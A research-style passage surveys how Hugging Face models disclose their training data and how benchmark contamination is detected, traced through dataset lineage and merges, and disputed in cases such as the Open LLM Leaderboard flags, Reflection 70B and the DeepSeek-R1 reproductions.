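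Downloads are concentrated even among the most popular models. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, took a snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of the downloads within that group, the top 100 had 53.4% and the top 500 had 79.1%. A reader could therefore check the documentation behind nearly four-fifths of these downloads by reading 500 model cards.

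This also makes a weighted rate sensitive to a few judgements. The most downloaded model in Friedman's snapshot was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is used to compare sentences. It had 9.1% of the downloads, so changing whether its training data counts as disclosed would move the group's weighted disclosure rate by about nine points.

Longpre and colleagues reduce this problem by removing repeat downloads from their count. Their whole study covers 2.2 billion downloads over five years. On Hugging Face's raw count, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone had 1.55 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. Much of the raw traffic comes from software that fetches a model automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its testing.

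For this reason the study's main analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old when it was downloaded. The paper does not state whether the disclosure figures use this filter, which could change them substantially. Of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026, 13 were released in 2022 and none in 2026. If older models are better documented, a count of all downloads would show more disclosure than a count restricted to new models. The restricted count probably better reflects what people are choosing now.

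Some published concentration figures conflict. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the same 49.6% belongs to the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week, so the spring report appears to have oversimplified the description. It also puts the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at about half, while the summer figure is 85.6%. Growth of the Hub cannot explain this difference, because lifetime downloads do not go down, yet Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with 200 or more downloads by August 2025 and the summer figures imply about 426,000 a year later. Unless owners removed hundreds of thousands of these models, the reports must use different counting methods, though downloads are highly concentrated under either one.

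### Why the published rates differ

The main rates from this section and the last are as follows:

| Study | Unit counted | Sample | What counts as disclosed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepe and colleagues | Model pages | All 159,132 models, 2023 | A dataset tag | 14% |
| Ajibode and colleagues | Model pages | 52,227 language models with an identifiable base, 2024 | A dataset in the metadata | 15.6% |
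| Schölzel | Model pages | Repositories with at least three likes, 2023 | Training data in the metadata | About 30% |
| Erfan and colleagues | Model pages | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, 2026 | A dataset entry a program can read | 39.4% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads | 2,875 of the most downloaded models, 2025 | All main datasets named and public | 39.8% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads | The same | Any information about the data | 56.9% |
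| Pepe and colleagues | Model pages | 389 of the most downloaded models, 2023 | Any dataset information in the card | 58% (61% in the paper's summary) |

An invented example shows how such different rates can all be right. Suppose a site has ten models with 1,000 downloads in total. Model A has 600 downloads and was trained on public datasets, which its developers list only in a paper. Model B has 200 downloads, and its metadata lists a private dataset. The other eight have 25 downloads each. One of these has a public dataset listed in its metadata, and the other seven have no information about their training data.

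Of all downloads of the ten models, 62.5% go to models whose training data is public and 17.5% to models with no information about their data. When each model counts equally, a program that reads the metadata finds a dataset for 20% of them, and a person who also reads the papers finds some information for 30%.

The gap between 15.6% and 39.4% is mainly due to popularity. The 39.4% and 39.8% figures are close only by coincidence. An entry that names a private dataset counts only towards the 39.4%, while one whose public dataset appears only in a paper counts only towards the 39.8%.

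The 61% figure is higher mainly because it includes vague and unavailable datasets. Longpre and colleagues' equivalent for the same year is 76.6% of downloads, and Pepe and colleagues' figure is 69% without the reinforcement-learning models. The remaining gap is about what one might expect when annotators also read papers and give popular models more weight.

### The missing rate

None of these studies gives a rate for fine-tuned models alone that is both weighted by use and based on verified declarations. Ajibode and colleagues' 22.3% is for fine-tuned models, but it is a percentage of pages and relies on what uploaders entered. Longpre and colleagues weight by use, but they combine base models, fine-tuned models and quantized copies in one figure.

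The annotators recorded how each of the 2,875 models was derived, which training methods its developers used and whether the data was available. Cross-tabulating those labels would give a download-weighted rate for popular fine-tuned models, excluding quantized copies.

The annotators read the declarations but did not check any of them against a training run, and the page counts did not involve such checks either. Checking could only lower the 39.8% figure, but giving quantized copies the labels of their originals would probably raise it.

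## Benchmark questions in unnamed or reused training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models. The questions are usually public, and often the answers are too, so they can end up in training data, either because someone adds them on purpose or because they are part of a larger collection. This is called benchmark overlap, or contamination. A model that has trained on the test questions may get them right by recalling them, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new ones. Anyone who has the training data can search it for the questions. If a model's page doesn't name the data, readers have only the score, and they can't tell from it whether it is inflated.

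### Searching the data for test questions

The simplest check cuts each test question into overlapping sequences of, for example, ten words and searches the training data for exact matches to any of them. Developers use different lengths. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI used 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. The method is quick, but it misses a question if someone has changed at least one word in every sequence. It also produces false alarms in tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. MMLU has many questions about whether two statements are true, and their answer options (such as "True, True" and "False, False") can match word for word even when the statements are unrelated.

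A similarity search compares texts by meaning. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and a program looks for training examples whose lists are close to that of each test question. This catches many paraphrases, but someone has to choose a cut-off for how similar two texts must be to count as a match. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, Yang and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.8 could work for abstract algebra but would miss paraphrased sociology questions. A cut-off of 0.4 would make many unrelated algebra questions look like copies.

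Yang and colleagues therefore added a second step. For each test question, the similarity search retrieves the few closest training examples, and a strong language model such as GPT-4 judges whether any of them is the same question reworded. Without the search, comparing the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a Python programming test, with every example in a dataset of 20,000 would take about 3.3 million judgements. Judging only the closest example for each task takes 164, but it misses any paraphrase that the search ranked second or lower.

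### A small model trained on paraphrased tests

Yang and colleagues also tested whether training on paraphrased questions inflates scores as training on the originals does. They had a language model reword the questions in three benchmarks. A program then checked each new version and had the model reword the question again if word matching still recognised it. One question from GSM8K, a test of school-level maths, begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". In the paraphrase, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". The two versions have the same numbers and solution but share no run of more than four words.

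The researchers then fine-tuned models with 13 billion parameters on the paraphrases and tested them on the original questions. For MMLU, they trained for 16 passes over the paraphrased test.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

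These scores were on a par with those of GPT-4, a far more capable model, which got 67.0 on HumanEval. Looser rewording helped less in programming. CodeLlama 13B reached only 48.2 after training on HumanEval solutions that the researchers had translated from Python into C, but Llama 2 13B still reached 80.9 on MMLU after training on questions and options translated into Chinese.

Yang and colleagues compared the detection methods on sets of 200 question pairs. Half the pairs were a question and its paraphrase, and half were random. They scored each method on a scale where 1 is perfect, random guessing gets 0.5, and finding no true paraphrases gets 0. Matching ten-word runs scored 0 on the paraphrases in every subject they tried. The two-step method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on the English MMLU paraphrases and 0.995 on the Python ones.

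Word matching found none of the paraphrased test questions because the researchers had already rejected any paraphrase it could catch. The result shows that someone can easily evade the check on purpose, but not how often the check misses accidental rewording. The models were also trained only on paraphrased test questions, whereas an ordinary fine-tuning dataset would have a few of them among many thousands of other examples.

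Some ordinary datasets contain benchmark questions. Yang and colleagues ran their two-step method on several public collections. In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises, they found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval tasks (12.8%). In MathInstruct, they found 769 of the 5,000 test questions (15.4%) from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

Training data can overlap with benchmark questions even if nobody copied them. An OpenAI model wrote the CodeAlpaca exercises, and one that matches a benchmark question asks for a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, which any programming course might set. MATH's official training portion also overlaps with its test portion. One training question asks how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11, and a test question asks how many are multiples of 11. A developer who uses only the training portion, as intended,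 still trains on reworded versions of 79 test questions.

### What outsiders can try without the data

Someone without the training data can give a model the first half of a test question and see whether it produces the second half. Yang and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a model may complete a predictable sentence it has never seen, and a model trained on paraphrases may not reproduce the original wording. Other options are membership inference, which tests statistically whether a given text was in the training data, and writing new questions to see whether the model scores as well on them. An outsider can also compare a fine-tuned model's scores with those of the model it started from, or trace which models and datasets went into it.

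In 2023, Yang and colleagues called detecting benchmark questions without access to the training data an open problem. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) tested several techniques on mathematical questions and found that none reliably separated the questions a model had trained on from the others. The questions it had trained on had entered the pretraining data by accident, and Mathis suggests that overlap from fine-tuning may be easier to detect.

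### Flags on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard tried most of these approaches in 2023 and 2024. Anyone could submit a downloadable language model to this public leaderboard. Hugging Face ran each model through six public tests and ranked it by its average score. According to Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*, an interview with the lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard launched in summer 2023 and had evaluated more than 7,500 models about a year later.

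Even a small overlap between training data and benchmark questions could noticeably change a model's rank. Five extra points on one of the six tests raise the average by 0.83. That is more than four times the gap between two successive versions of una-cybertron-7b, which averaged 69.49 and 69.67.

Hugging Face relied on users to report suspicious models. Its staff explained that testing every model would take a lot of computing power, because the evaluations had not saved the probabilities that the test needed. When they accepted a report, they added the model to a list in the leaderboard's code, with a link to the discussion. Nathan Habib made one such change, labelled *flag model*. In late 2023, they also began hiding flagged models from the default view, but the models stayed on the Hub.

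Users sometimes had very little evidence of what a model was trained on. *[FLAG] Suspiciously high MMLU score for LoKuS-13B*, llama-anon points to a folder name in the model's configuration file, left over from the computer where the model was made, that identified the starting model as a version of trurl-2. llama-anon took this to explain the high score. Someone, evidently the uploader, replied that the model was only an experiment and that Hugging Face could remove it.

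A larger case began when a user reported, in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, that both datasets contained prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's six tests, which asks about common misconceptions. The thread soon included a list of ten suspect models from the top 20. Because SOLAR's developers had named their dataset precisely, someone outside the team could point out that SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had been trained on a cleaned copy of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts. That model and a fine-tuned version of SOLAR were then removed from the list.

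Of the remaining eight models, only LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO had been trained directly on one of the two datasets. The user traced the other seven back to that model, mostly through merges, but relied on memory for two whose pages had disappeared. A Hugging Face employee tested the models, reported overlap with at least TruthfulQA, and had them flagged.

### Why the test scores could not settle a case

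Staff and users ran a test that compares the probabilities a model gives to the benchmark text with those from a reference model. The test produces a score between 0 and 1, and according to the tool's instructions, a score above 0.85 indicates that the model probably trained on the benchmark.

In clefourrier's *Discussion thread* on model scores, a user applied the test to a model trained on MetaMath, a dataset of rewritten maths problems, and got 0.96 for GSM8K. The same user got 0.80 for a model they had no reason to suspect. Another user retested the second model without specifying the same reference model and got 0.98. In *Tool*, which introduced a public page for running the test, Yeyito found that Mistral-7B, the base model for many of the suspected models, scored 0.91 before fine-tuning. Some models fine-tuned from it scored lower, at 0.7 to 0.8. Yeyito asked people not to use the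 results to accuse anyone of cheating, and later stopped testing because of the cost.

Fourrier, who posts as clefourrier, at first assumed that every model fine-tuned on MetaMath had overlap with GSM8K. One of MetaMath's developers replied that the team had rewritten questions only from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, and linked to the full data and the code that produced it. The discussion then turned to whether GSM8K's own training and test portions resemble each other, which anyone can check by reading them. Fourrier concluded that people could keep using MetaMath, and that Hugging Face would remove any affected test questions if it found them. If the developers had withheld the data, readers would have had only their assurance to weigh against a result of 0.96.

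### The UNA models

On 5 December 2023, a developer released una-xaberius-34b-v1beta, a fine-tuned version of the base model Yi-34B. Four days later it topped the leaderboard with an average score of 74.18. In *Model Card for una-xaberius-34b-v1-beta*, Xavier M. (2023) credits a method called Uniform Neural Alignment (UNA), described only as "A formula & A technique to TAME models", and says that a paper will follow soon and the code when time allows.

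The card's text describes the training data as "multiple datasets", but its metadata names four, which Hugging Face displays at the top of the page. One is from the developer's own account, and another is the cleaned copy of UltraFeedback. A metadata count like those in the earlier sections would therefore include this model among those that disclosed their training data. But nobody could repeat the training without the method, or tell whether there was a fifth dataset.

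A user opened a thread asking Hugging Face to flag the model, and it drew 125 comments, according to a Hugging Face activity page. Someone later started a thread on the model's own page because they could not find the model on the leaderboard, where a flagged model would not appear. Hugging Face did flag another model in the series, una-cybertron-7b-v3-OMA, but not the earlier una-cybertron-7b-v2.

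The developer, who posts as fblgit, defended the models in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a discussion that the user rishiraj began in early 2024. The developer argued that a few leaked maths questions could not add two points on ARC, a science test, and that Hugging Face should therefore replace GSM8K rather than conduct a witch hunt, since flagging models over maths would mean flagging the whole top 50. The argument about ARC is reasonable, because overlap with one test should not raise scores much on an unrelated one. But the models' training data could still overlap with ARC itself, and only checking that data could rule this out.

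### How merging spread the problem

The same discussion covered Marcoroni-7B-v3, a descendant of the UNA models. Somebody had merged una-cybertron-7b-v2 with other models, and a second developer had trained the result further on undisclosed pairs of better and worse answers. Users pointed out that Marcoroni's ancestry included a close relative of a flagged model. They also noted that it scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it came from, which one user considered impossible unless its training data overlapped with the benchmark. That claim is too strong, since preference training might improve a model's answers to questions about misconceptions, but the size of the jump was a fair reason to ask for the data. The discussion contains no reply from Marcoroni's developer. The model was never flagged, because it disappeared from Hugging Face and staff do not usually flag models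 that are already gone.

By then, other people had merged it into new models. One popular formula for merging weights, spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), finds a point between two models along a curve. Merging takes little computing power. The person doing it may not know what the original models were trained on, so they can pass on overlap with benchmark questions without realising it.

People also tended to merge models near the top of the leaderboard, so if overlap had inflated a model's score, others were more likely to choose it. Its descendants would then fill the top places and attract further merges. One user traced a line from Marcoroni to Marcoro14-7B-slerp, then to a fine-tuned version of that model, and then to Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B. The maker of the Beagle models, mlabonne, agreed that Hugging Face should flag them, was embarrassed to have spread the problem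 unknowingly, and had started a new series of merges from cleaner models.

MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported a similar spread from two models, Garrulus and Turdus. Turdus's author acknowledged overlap with the Winogrande benchmark. Several of Turdus's descendants were merges of models that were themselves merges. At that point, every 7-billion-parameter model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to have the problem, and NeuralBeagle14-7B's maker said it probably did too.

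These users inferred the overlap from the models' ancestry, and few measured how much of it survived each merge. They could trace that ancestry only as far back as people had documented their models. Several asked Hugging Face to require submitters to declare their training data and parent models. Fourrier replied in the discussion of merging that the leaderboard already required a model card and a licence tag, but that there was no good way to enforce declarations of fine-tuning data. The licence requirement may partly explain why licence entries are so much more common on the Hub than dataset entries.

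Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's six tests in June 2024. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says Hugging Face did so because the best models were approaching human scores on the old tests and test answers had leaked into training sets. Some models moved by as many as 59 places under the new tests, but these shifts don't measure overlap between the old tests and training data, because the new tests were also harder and covered different skills. Hugging Face closed the second version of the leaderboard in March 2025, as its tests became less relevant to what newer models could do.

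### Tracing datasets back to their sources

The flagged models mostly had gaps in their documentation, but a model whose page names every dataset correctly can have the same problem, because developers often build datasets out of other datasets. Two studies from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory map which datasets contributed to which others. *OpenDataArena* (OpenDataArena Team, 2025) started from 70 highly rated fine-tuning datasets and reached 411 datasets with 941 such links between them. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started from 83 and reached 430 datasets with 971 links.

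Both studies use language models to read the documentation, in much the same way:

1. A program confirms that the dataset exists on the Hub and finds its release date. It sets aside anything older than 2020.
2. The language models read the dataset's README and follow its links to papers, blog posts and code.
3. They list the datasets that the developers used as sources, leaving out any that appear only as a comparison or a test. For each one they record how the developers used it, how confident the identification is, and the passage that supports it.
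4. Another language model merges duplicate entries, matches informal names to exact names on the Hub, and discards links without adequate evidence. In Li and colleagues' version, it also rejects any link where the supposed source is newer than the dataset made from it.

The program then repeats the steps for each source it finds, and for the sources of those sources, until it reaches datasets with no documented origin. People review the links for which the language models' confidence was low.

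The graph depends on documentation, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot recover a source that a dataset's creators failed to mention or chose to conceal. A dataset with an undisclosed source appears at the edge of the graph, where it looks like original work. This could affect many entries, since most datasets on the Hub had no documentation in 2023. The two studies also share a method and some researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

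A link alone does not establish that test questions passed along it. For that, Li and colleagues searched the datasets for exact copies of questions from five benchmarks. Some of their results are:

| Training dataset | Benchmark | Questions found | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-RL-Data | Omni-MATH | 4,265 of 4,406 | 96.80% |
| DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset | Omni-MATH | 3,502 of 4,406 | 79.48% |
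| Big-Math-RL-Verified | Omni-MATH | 2,554 of 4,406 | 57.97% |
| Caco-1.3M | Omni-MATH | 1,672 of 4,406 | 37.95% |
| Open-Platypus | TheoremQA | 564 of 799 | 70.59% |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | TheoremQA | 498 of 799 | 62.33% |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | TheoremQA | 371 of 799 | 46.43% |
| DeepCoder-Preview-Dataset | LiveCodeBench | 89 of 101 | 88.12% |
| UltraFeedback | TruthfulQA | 811 of 817 | 99.27% |

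The last row is the dataset that leaderboard users had complained about in 2023. It contains nearly the whole of TruthfulQA.

The three TheoremQA rows form a chain, since OpenHermes-2.5 drew on Open-Platypus and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled drew on OpenHermes-2.5. The overlap shrinks at each step, but almost half the benchmark remains after three steps. The overlap may disappear in other datasets, such as ScaleDiff-Math, which is five steps from TheoremQA and for which Li and colleagues report no overlap rate. Someone may have filtered out the questions along the way, or reworded them so that an exact search no longer finds them.

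LiveCodeBench regularly adds new programming problems so that it can test models on problems they have not seen. Once those problems are public, developers can include them in training data, and DeepCoder-Preview-Dataset contains most of LiveCodeBench version 5.

### What the 37.95% measures

Caco-1.3M is a collection of about 1.3 million maths examples. Li and colleagues searched it for 4,406 questions from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, and 1,672 of them (37.95%) appear in it word for word. If each appears once, the matching questions make up about 0.13% of the dataset.

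The figure could underestimate the overlap, because an exact search misses paraphrases, and Yang and colleagues' experiment showed that paraphrases can be nearly as useful to a model as the originals. Li and colleagues compared only the questions, and they did not test how much the overlap raises the score of a model trained on Caco.

According to the graph, Caco uses Omni-MATH only indirectly, through DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and Big-Math-RL-Verified, which both include it as a source. The Omni-MATH questions most likely reached Caco this way, though some may have arrived another way, since olympiad problems circulate widely and several datasets could contain the same text from the same website.

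Now suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on Caco and nothing else, and fills in the dataset field like this:

```
datasets:
- LHL3341/Caco-1.3M
```

The entry is accurate and complete, and anyone can download the data. But a visitor who sees that the model scored well on Omni-MATH has no reason to connect that score to the training data. To find the connection, they would have to read the documentation for Caco and for each of its two sources, and recognise the benchmark's name. If they already suspected that the test questions were in the data, they could also search its 1.3 million examples for them. The developer could easily have missed the connection too.

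Caco is a fairly simple case compared with AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled. The OpenDataArena Team found that the latter names 19 sources directly and traced 435 further back, a total that must count some datasets more than once because the whole graph has only 411. The practical place to record overlap is the page of the dataset where it first occurs, with a warning that later developers carry forward, because a complete list of ancestors on every model page would be unreadable. One user in the leaderboard discussions similarly proposed clear labels on affected datasets and a warning on the card of every affected model.

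### When overlap makes little difference

The share of a benchmark's questions that appear in the training data limits how much they can raise a model's score. Suppose a model would get 40% of Omni-MATH right without training on any of it, but its training data contains 37.95% of the questions. If it answers all of those correctly from memory and still gets 40% of the others, its score rises to about 63%. This is the worst case, and a model trained on each question once among 1.3 million examples is unlikely to memorize them all. Smaller overlaps have little effect even in the worst case. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of about 0.5% of MMLU's questions in WizardLM-Evol-Instruct, a popular fine-tuning dataset, which could add no more than half a percentage point.

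Mathis directly examined how overlap affects accuracy and found modest gains at certain levels of difficulty. Overlap was unlikely to be the main reason for recent progress in mathematical reasoning. Like the detection results, these findings concern questions picked up during pretraining, so fine-tuning on a concentrated set of test questions could have a larger effect.

The two lineage studies together allow a rough estimate of how much copied test questions could raise a fine-tuned model's score, though neither study makes it. The OpenDataArena Team fine-tuned the same base models on different datasets. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled improved maths results the most, raising Qwen2.5-7B's average across nine tests by 37.7 points. One of those tests was Omni-MATH, and Li and colleagues found 28.94% of its questions in the dataset. If the nine tests count equally, those questions could have added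 at most 3.2 points to the average. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from elsewhere, unless the dataset also contains many questions from the other eight tests, which Li and colleagues did not check.

The same calculation is less reassuring for programming, where the dataset raised the average score on four tests by 18.5 points. One test was version 5 of LiveCodeBench, and Li and colleagues found 45 of 101 LiveCodeBench questions (44.55%) in the data. If both studies used the same questions, overlap could account for up to 11.1 of the 18.5 points. Because the dataset is public, anyone could check how much of the gain is real by removing those 45 questions from the test and scoring the model again.

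## Attempts to rebuild models whose data was withheld

Outsiders can search public training data for test questions and train on it again to see whether they get a similar model. When a developer withholds the data, people may still try to reproduce the developer's results, but they can mean quite different things by "reproduce".

| What someone does | What they need | Possible without the training data? |
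|---|---|---|
| Runs the published tests again on the released model | The weights and the test settings | Yes |
| Trains the same base model again on the same data | The data, the base model and the training settings | No |
| Trains a model on other data and aims for similar scores | A base model and a source of substitute data | Yes, with guesswork |

Without the original data, outsiders can't repeat the training, but anyone who can download the weights can still run the tests if the developer has published details such as the prompts and the number of attempts per question. Building a substitute dataset is harder, and how closely it matches the original depends largely on how well the developer described that data.

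### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it the world's top open-source model, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024). Its training was meant to make it check its own drafts. In an example from The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*, the model first says Venus is the planet closest to the sun, then corrects this to Mercury.

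The model card, which survives in a copy at DeepInfra's *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B*, described the training data only as synthetic data generated by Glaive and named no dataset. Shumer later disclosed that he had invested a small amount in Glaive, a startup that makes such data. According to the card, the developers also used LLM Decontaminator, the tool that Yang and colleagues built for the two-step search described in the previous section, to check all the benchmarks for overlap.

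Outside testers soon got much lower scores. Over the following weekend, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Reflection performed about as well as the older Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B, its base model. Shumer blamed a problem with the upload to Hugging Face. But Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reported on 10 September that Artificial Analysis could not match his results through a private connection to the model either. Another tester, Kristoph, tried a later version using the prompt Shumer's team recommended. His notes, which a user copied to a discussion on Hugging Face, cover eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Reflection scored within one or two percent of Llama 3.1 70B in all but one subject.

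Five days after making his claims, Shumer apologised and wrote that he "got ahead of myself", according to IBM. In early October, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem. He released the weights, the training data, the training scripts and the evaluation code. The dataset has about 60,100 rows, according to Glaive's activity page on Hugging Face. Chaudhary had found a bug in the way the original evaluation code handled responses from an external service, which had inflated some scores, including those for MATH and GSM8K. VentureBeat gives both sets of results:

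| Benchmark | Announced in September | Corrected in October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.94 | +1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval | 91 | 89.02 | −2.0 |
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 95.22 | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13 | 87.63 | −2.5 |

Chaudhary wrote that he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had hosted the model, objected that at least four had changed.

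### Why outsiders could not match Reflection's scores

Testing a model doesn't require its training data, so the missing data did not cause the mismatch. The evaluation bug was in the developers' own code, so it explains why some of the announced scores were too high, but not why outsiders who ran their own tests found the model no better than Llama 3.1 70B.

A faulty upload could explain some of that. Chaudhary admitted that he and Shumer had not checked whether people could easily download and run the model. But a faulty upload does not obviously explain the low scores that Artificial Analysis got through the private connection. The corrected scores also came from Glaive and are hard to reconcile with the outsiders' results.

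Releasing the data a month later could not settle whether the September model had been trained on it. A Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had time to fine-tune a new model that fitted his account. According to the activity page, Glaive last changed the dataset on 19 September and the weights on 24 September, both after the launch, so the dates do not rule this out. To settle the question, Chaudhary would have needed a verifiable record of the original training run.

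Withholding the data did prevent two other checks, one of which was for benchmark overlap. Until October, readers had only the developers' word that the training data contained no test questions. Chaudhary then reported that his tests had found no significant overlap, and others could now check this themselves.

They also could not check where the data came from. Users had noticed replies in which the model seemed to call itself Claude, Anthropic's model, and some suspected that Reflection's online service was passing their questions to Claude. Chaudhary could reproduce some of the odd replies but denied using Claude. When he released the training data, another Reddit user soon found many instances of "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used, and concluded that much of the data might have come from ChatGPT. The phrase alone does not prove this, but readers of the original card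 could not look for such evidence.

The release also made retraining possible. If an independent group had trained Llama 3.1 70B on Glaive's data and reproduced the corrected scores, that would have removed much of the suspicion. Shumer was still working on his own reproduction when VentureBeat published its report.

### How DeepSeek made its 800,000 examples

The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models are a better test of how much the missing data matters, because outsiders could roughly confirm their scores. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large open-weight model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. It also released the weights of six smaller, distilled models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned four of them from Qwen models and two from Llama models, using text written mostly by its larger models. It described this text but did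 not release it in full.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they made the examples:

1. They collected questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The maths questions came from competitions held before 2023.
2. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several responses to each question. Each response contained a reasoning trace, the working that leads to the answer.
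3. They kept only responses with correct answers. Fixed rules decided which answers were correct where possible. For other questions, another DeepSeek model, V3, compared the response with a reference answer.
4. They removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.
5. They added general examples, such as creative writing, translation, factual questions and questions about the model itself. Some came from the data they had already used to fine-tune V3.

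The resulting set had 804,745 examples, of which 49% were maths, 26% code, 22% general, and less than 3% science and logic combined. The researchers trained each small model on the whole set two or three times, with no reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's description is far more informative than Reflection's card, but an outsider still could not use it to recreate the same dataset. They would need the full list of questions, the V3 fine-tuning data and the intermediate version of R1, which is not among the weights that DeepSeek lists as released. The finished R1 is a slightly different teacher. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, while the intermediate version scored 74.0%.

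An expanded version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper contains the sentence "We also release SFT and RL data to the public at xxx", but nobody has replaced "xxx" with an address. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.) The version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, points readers to "data samples" and statistics. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* describes the post-training data as "not specified or documented". That is too harsh a summary of the expanded paper, though the public cannot get the full dataset.

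DeepSeek's own experiments give some idea of how much the data helped. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 examples instead, it scored 72.6%.

### Rerunning DeepSeek's tests

Hugging Face started Open-R1 in late January 2025 to rebuild the missing data and training code. According to Hugging Face's *Open-R1: Update #1*, the staff first checked whether they could match DeepSeek's published scores using the released weights. They eventually reproduced the scores for all six small models on four benchmarks.

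Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the project's code repository, describes its results as within about one to three standard deviations of DeepSeek's. The biggest gap was for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 63.0% on AIME 2024 in Hugging Face's test and 70.0% in DeepSeek's. Hugging Face thought the small differences probably came from the number of responses sampled per question, which DeepSeek had not specified for each benchmark. But the expanded DeepSeek paper gives that number as 64 for AIME, the same as Hugging Face used, so something else probably explains the AIME gaps.

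Scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, vary even more. This is the model that the rebuilding projects most often used for comparison, and its published scores on AIME 2024 include:

| Who tested it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, February 2025 | 43.3 |
| Hugging Face, in its repository | 50.8 and 51.3 |
| OpenThoughts project, 2025 paper | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek | 55.5 |
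| OpenThoughts project, earlier model card | 60 |

The last figure comes from Open Thoughts' *OpenThinker-7B*. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The highest and lowest scores equal 18 and 13 correct answers, and each may come from a single attempt. A rebuilt model that beats DeepSeek's by three or four points may therefore be no better. Comparisons are more reliable when the same people test both models in the same way, though one of the scores can still be wrong.

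### Open-R1's substitute data

Hugging Face planned to rebuild the small models first, then the reinforcement learning behind R1, and finally the whole process from base model to finished model. It released its first large dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, on 10 February 2025.

The questions came from NuminaMath 1.5, a public collection. According to Hugging Face's *Open R1: Update #2* (2025), the finished R1 generated at least two solutions to each of 400,000 problems. A program compared the final answers with the reference answers and found a correct solution for 55% of the problems. Some of the others failed only because the program could not parse the answer, so a Llama model judged a portion of the rejects and recovered 28,000 problems.

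The final dataset covers about 220,000 problems. Hugging Face split it in two because a model trained on one part of 94,000 problems did better than a model trained on the extended set. The extra problems, many from a Chinese school collection, were probably too easy. Hugging Face also tried using another model to pick the best of several correct solutions, but this worked no better than picking one at random.

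Because DeepSeek withheld the data, others had to use computing power to recreate it. Hugging Face needed about 32,000 processor-hours to generate 800,000 solutions at its faster rate of 25 per processor per hour. DeepSeek reports using only about 5,000 processor-hours on similar chips to create its fine-tuning datasets. The two figures may not cover the same work, but the replacement evidently took a lot of computing power, and it covered only maths.

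Hugging Face announced that a model trained on this data matched DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Its model scored 90.6 to DeepSeek's 91.6 on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and 36.7 to DeepSeek's 43.3 on AIME 2024. The AIME gap amounts to two problems, so the claim is plausible, but these results could not show a match very precisely. Hugging Face had also started from a version of Qwen already fine-tuned to follow instructions, while DeepSeek had started from the pretrained version.

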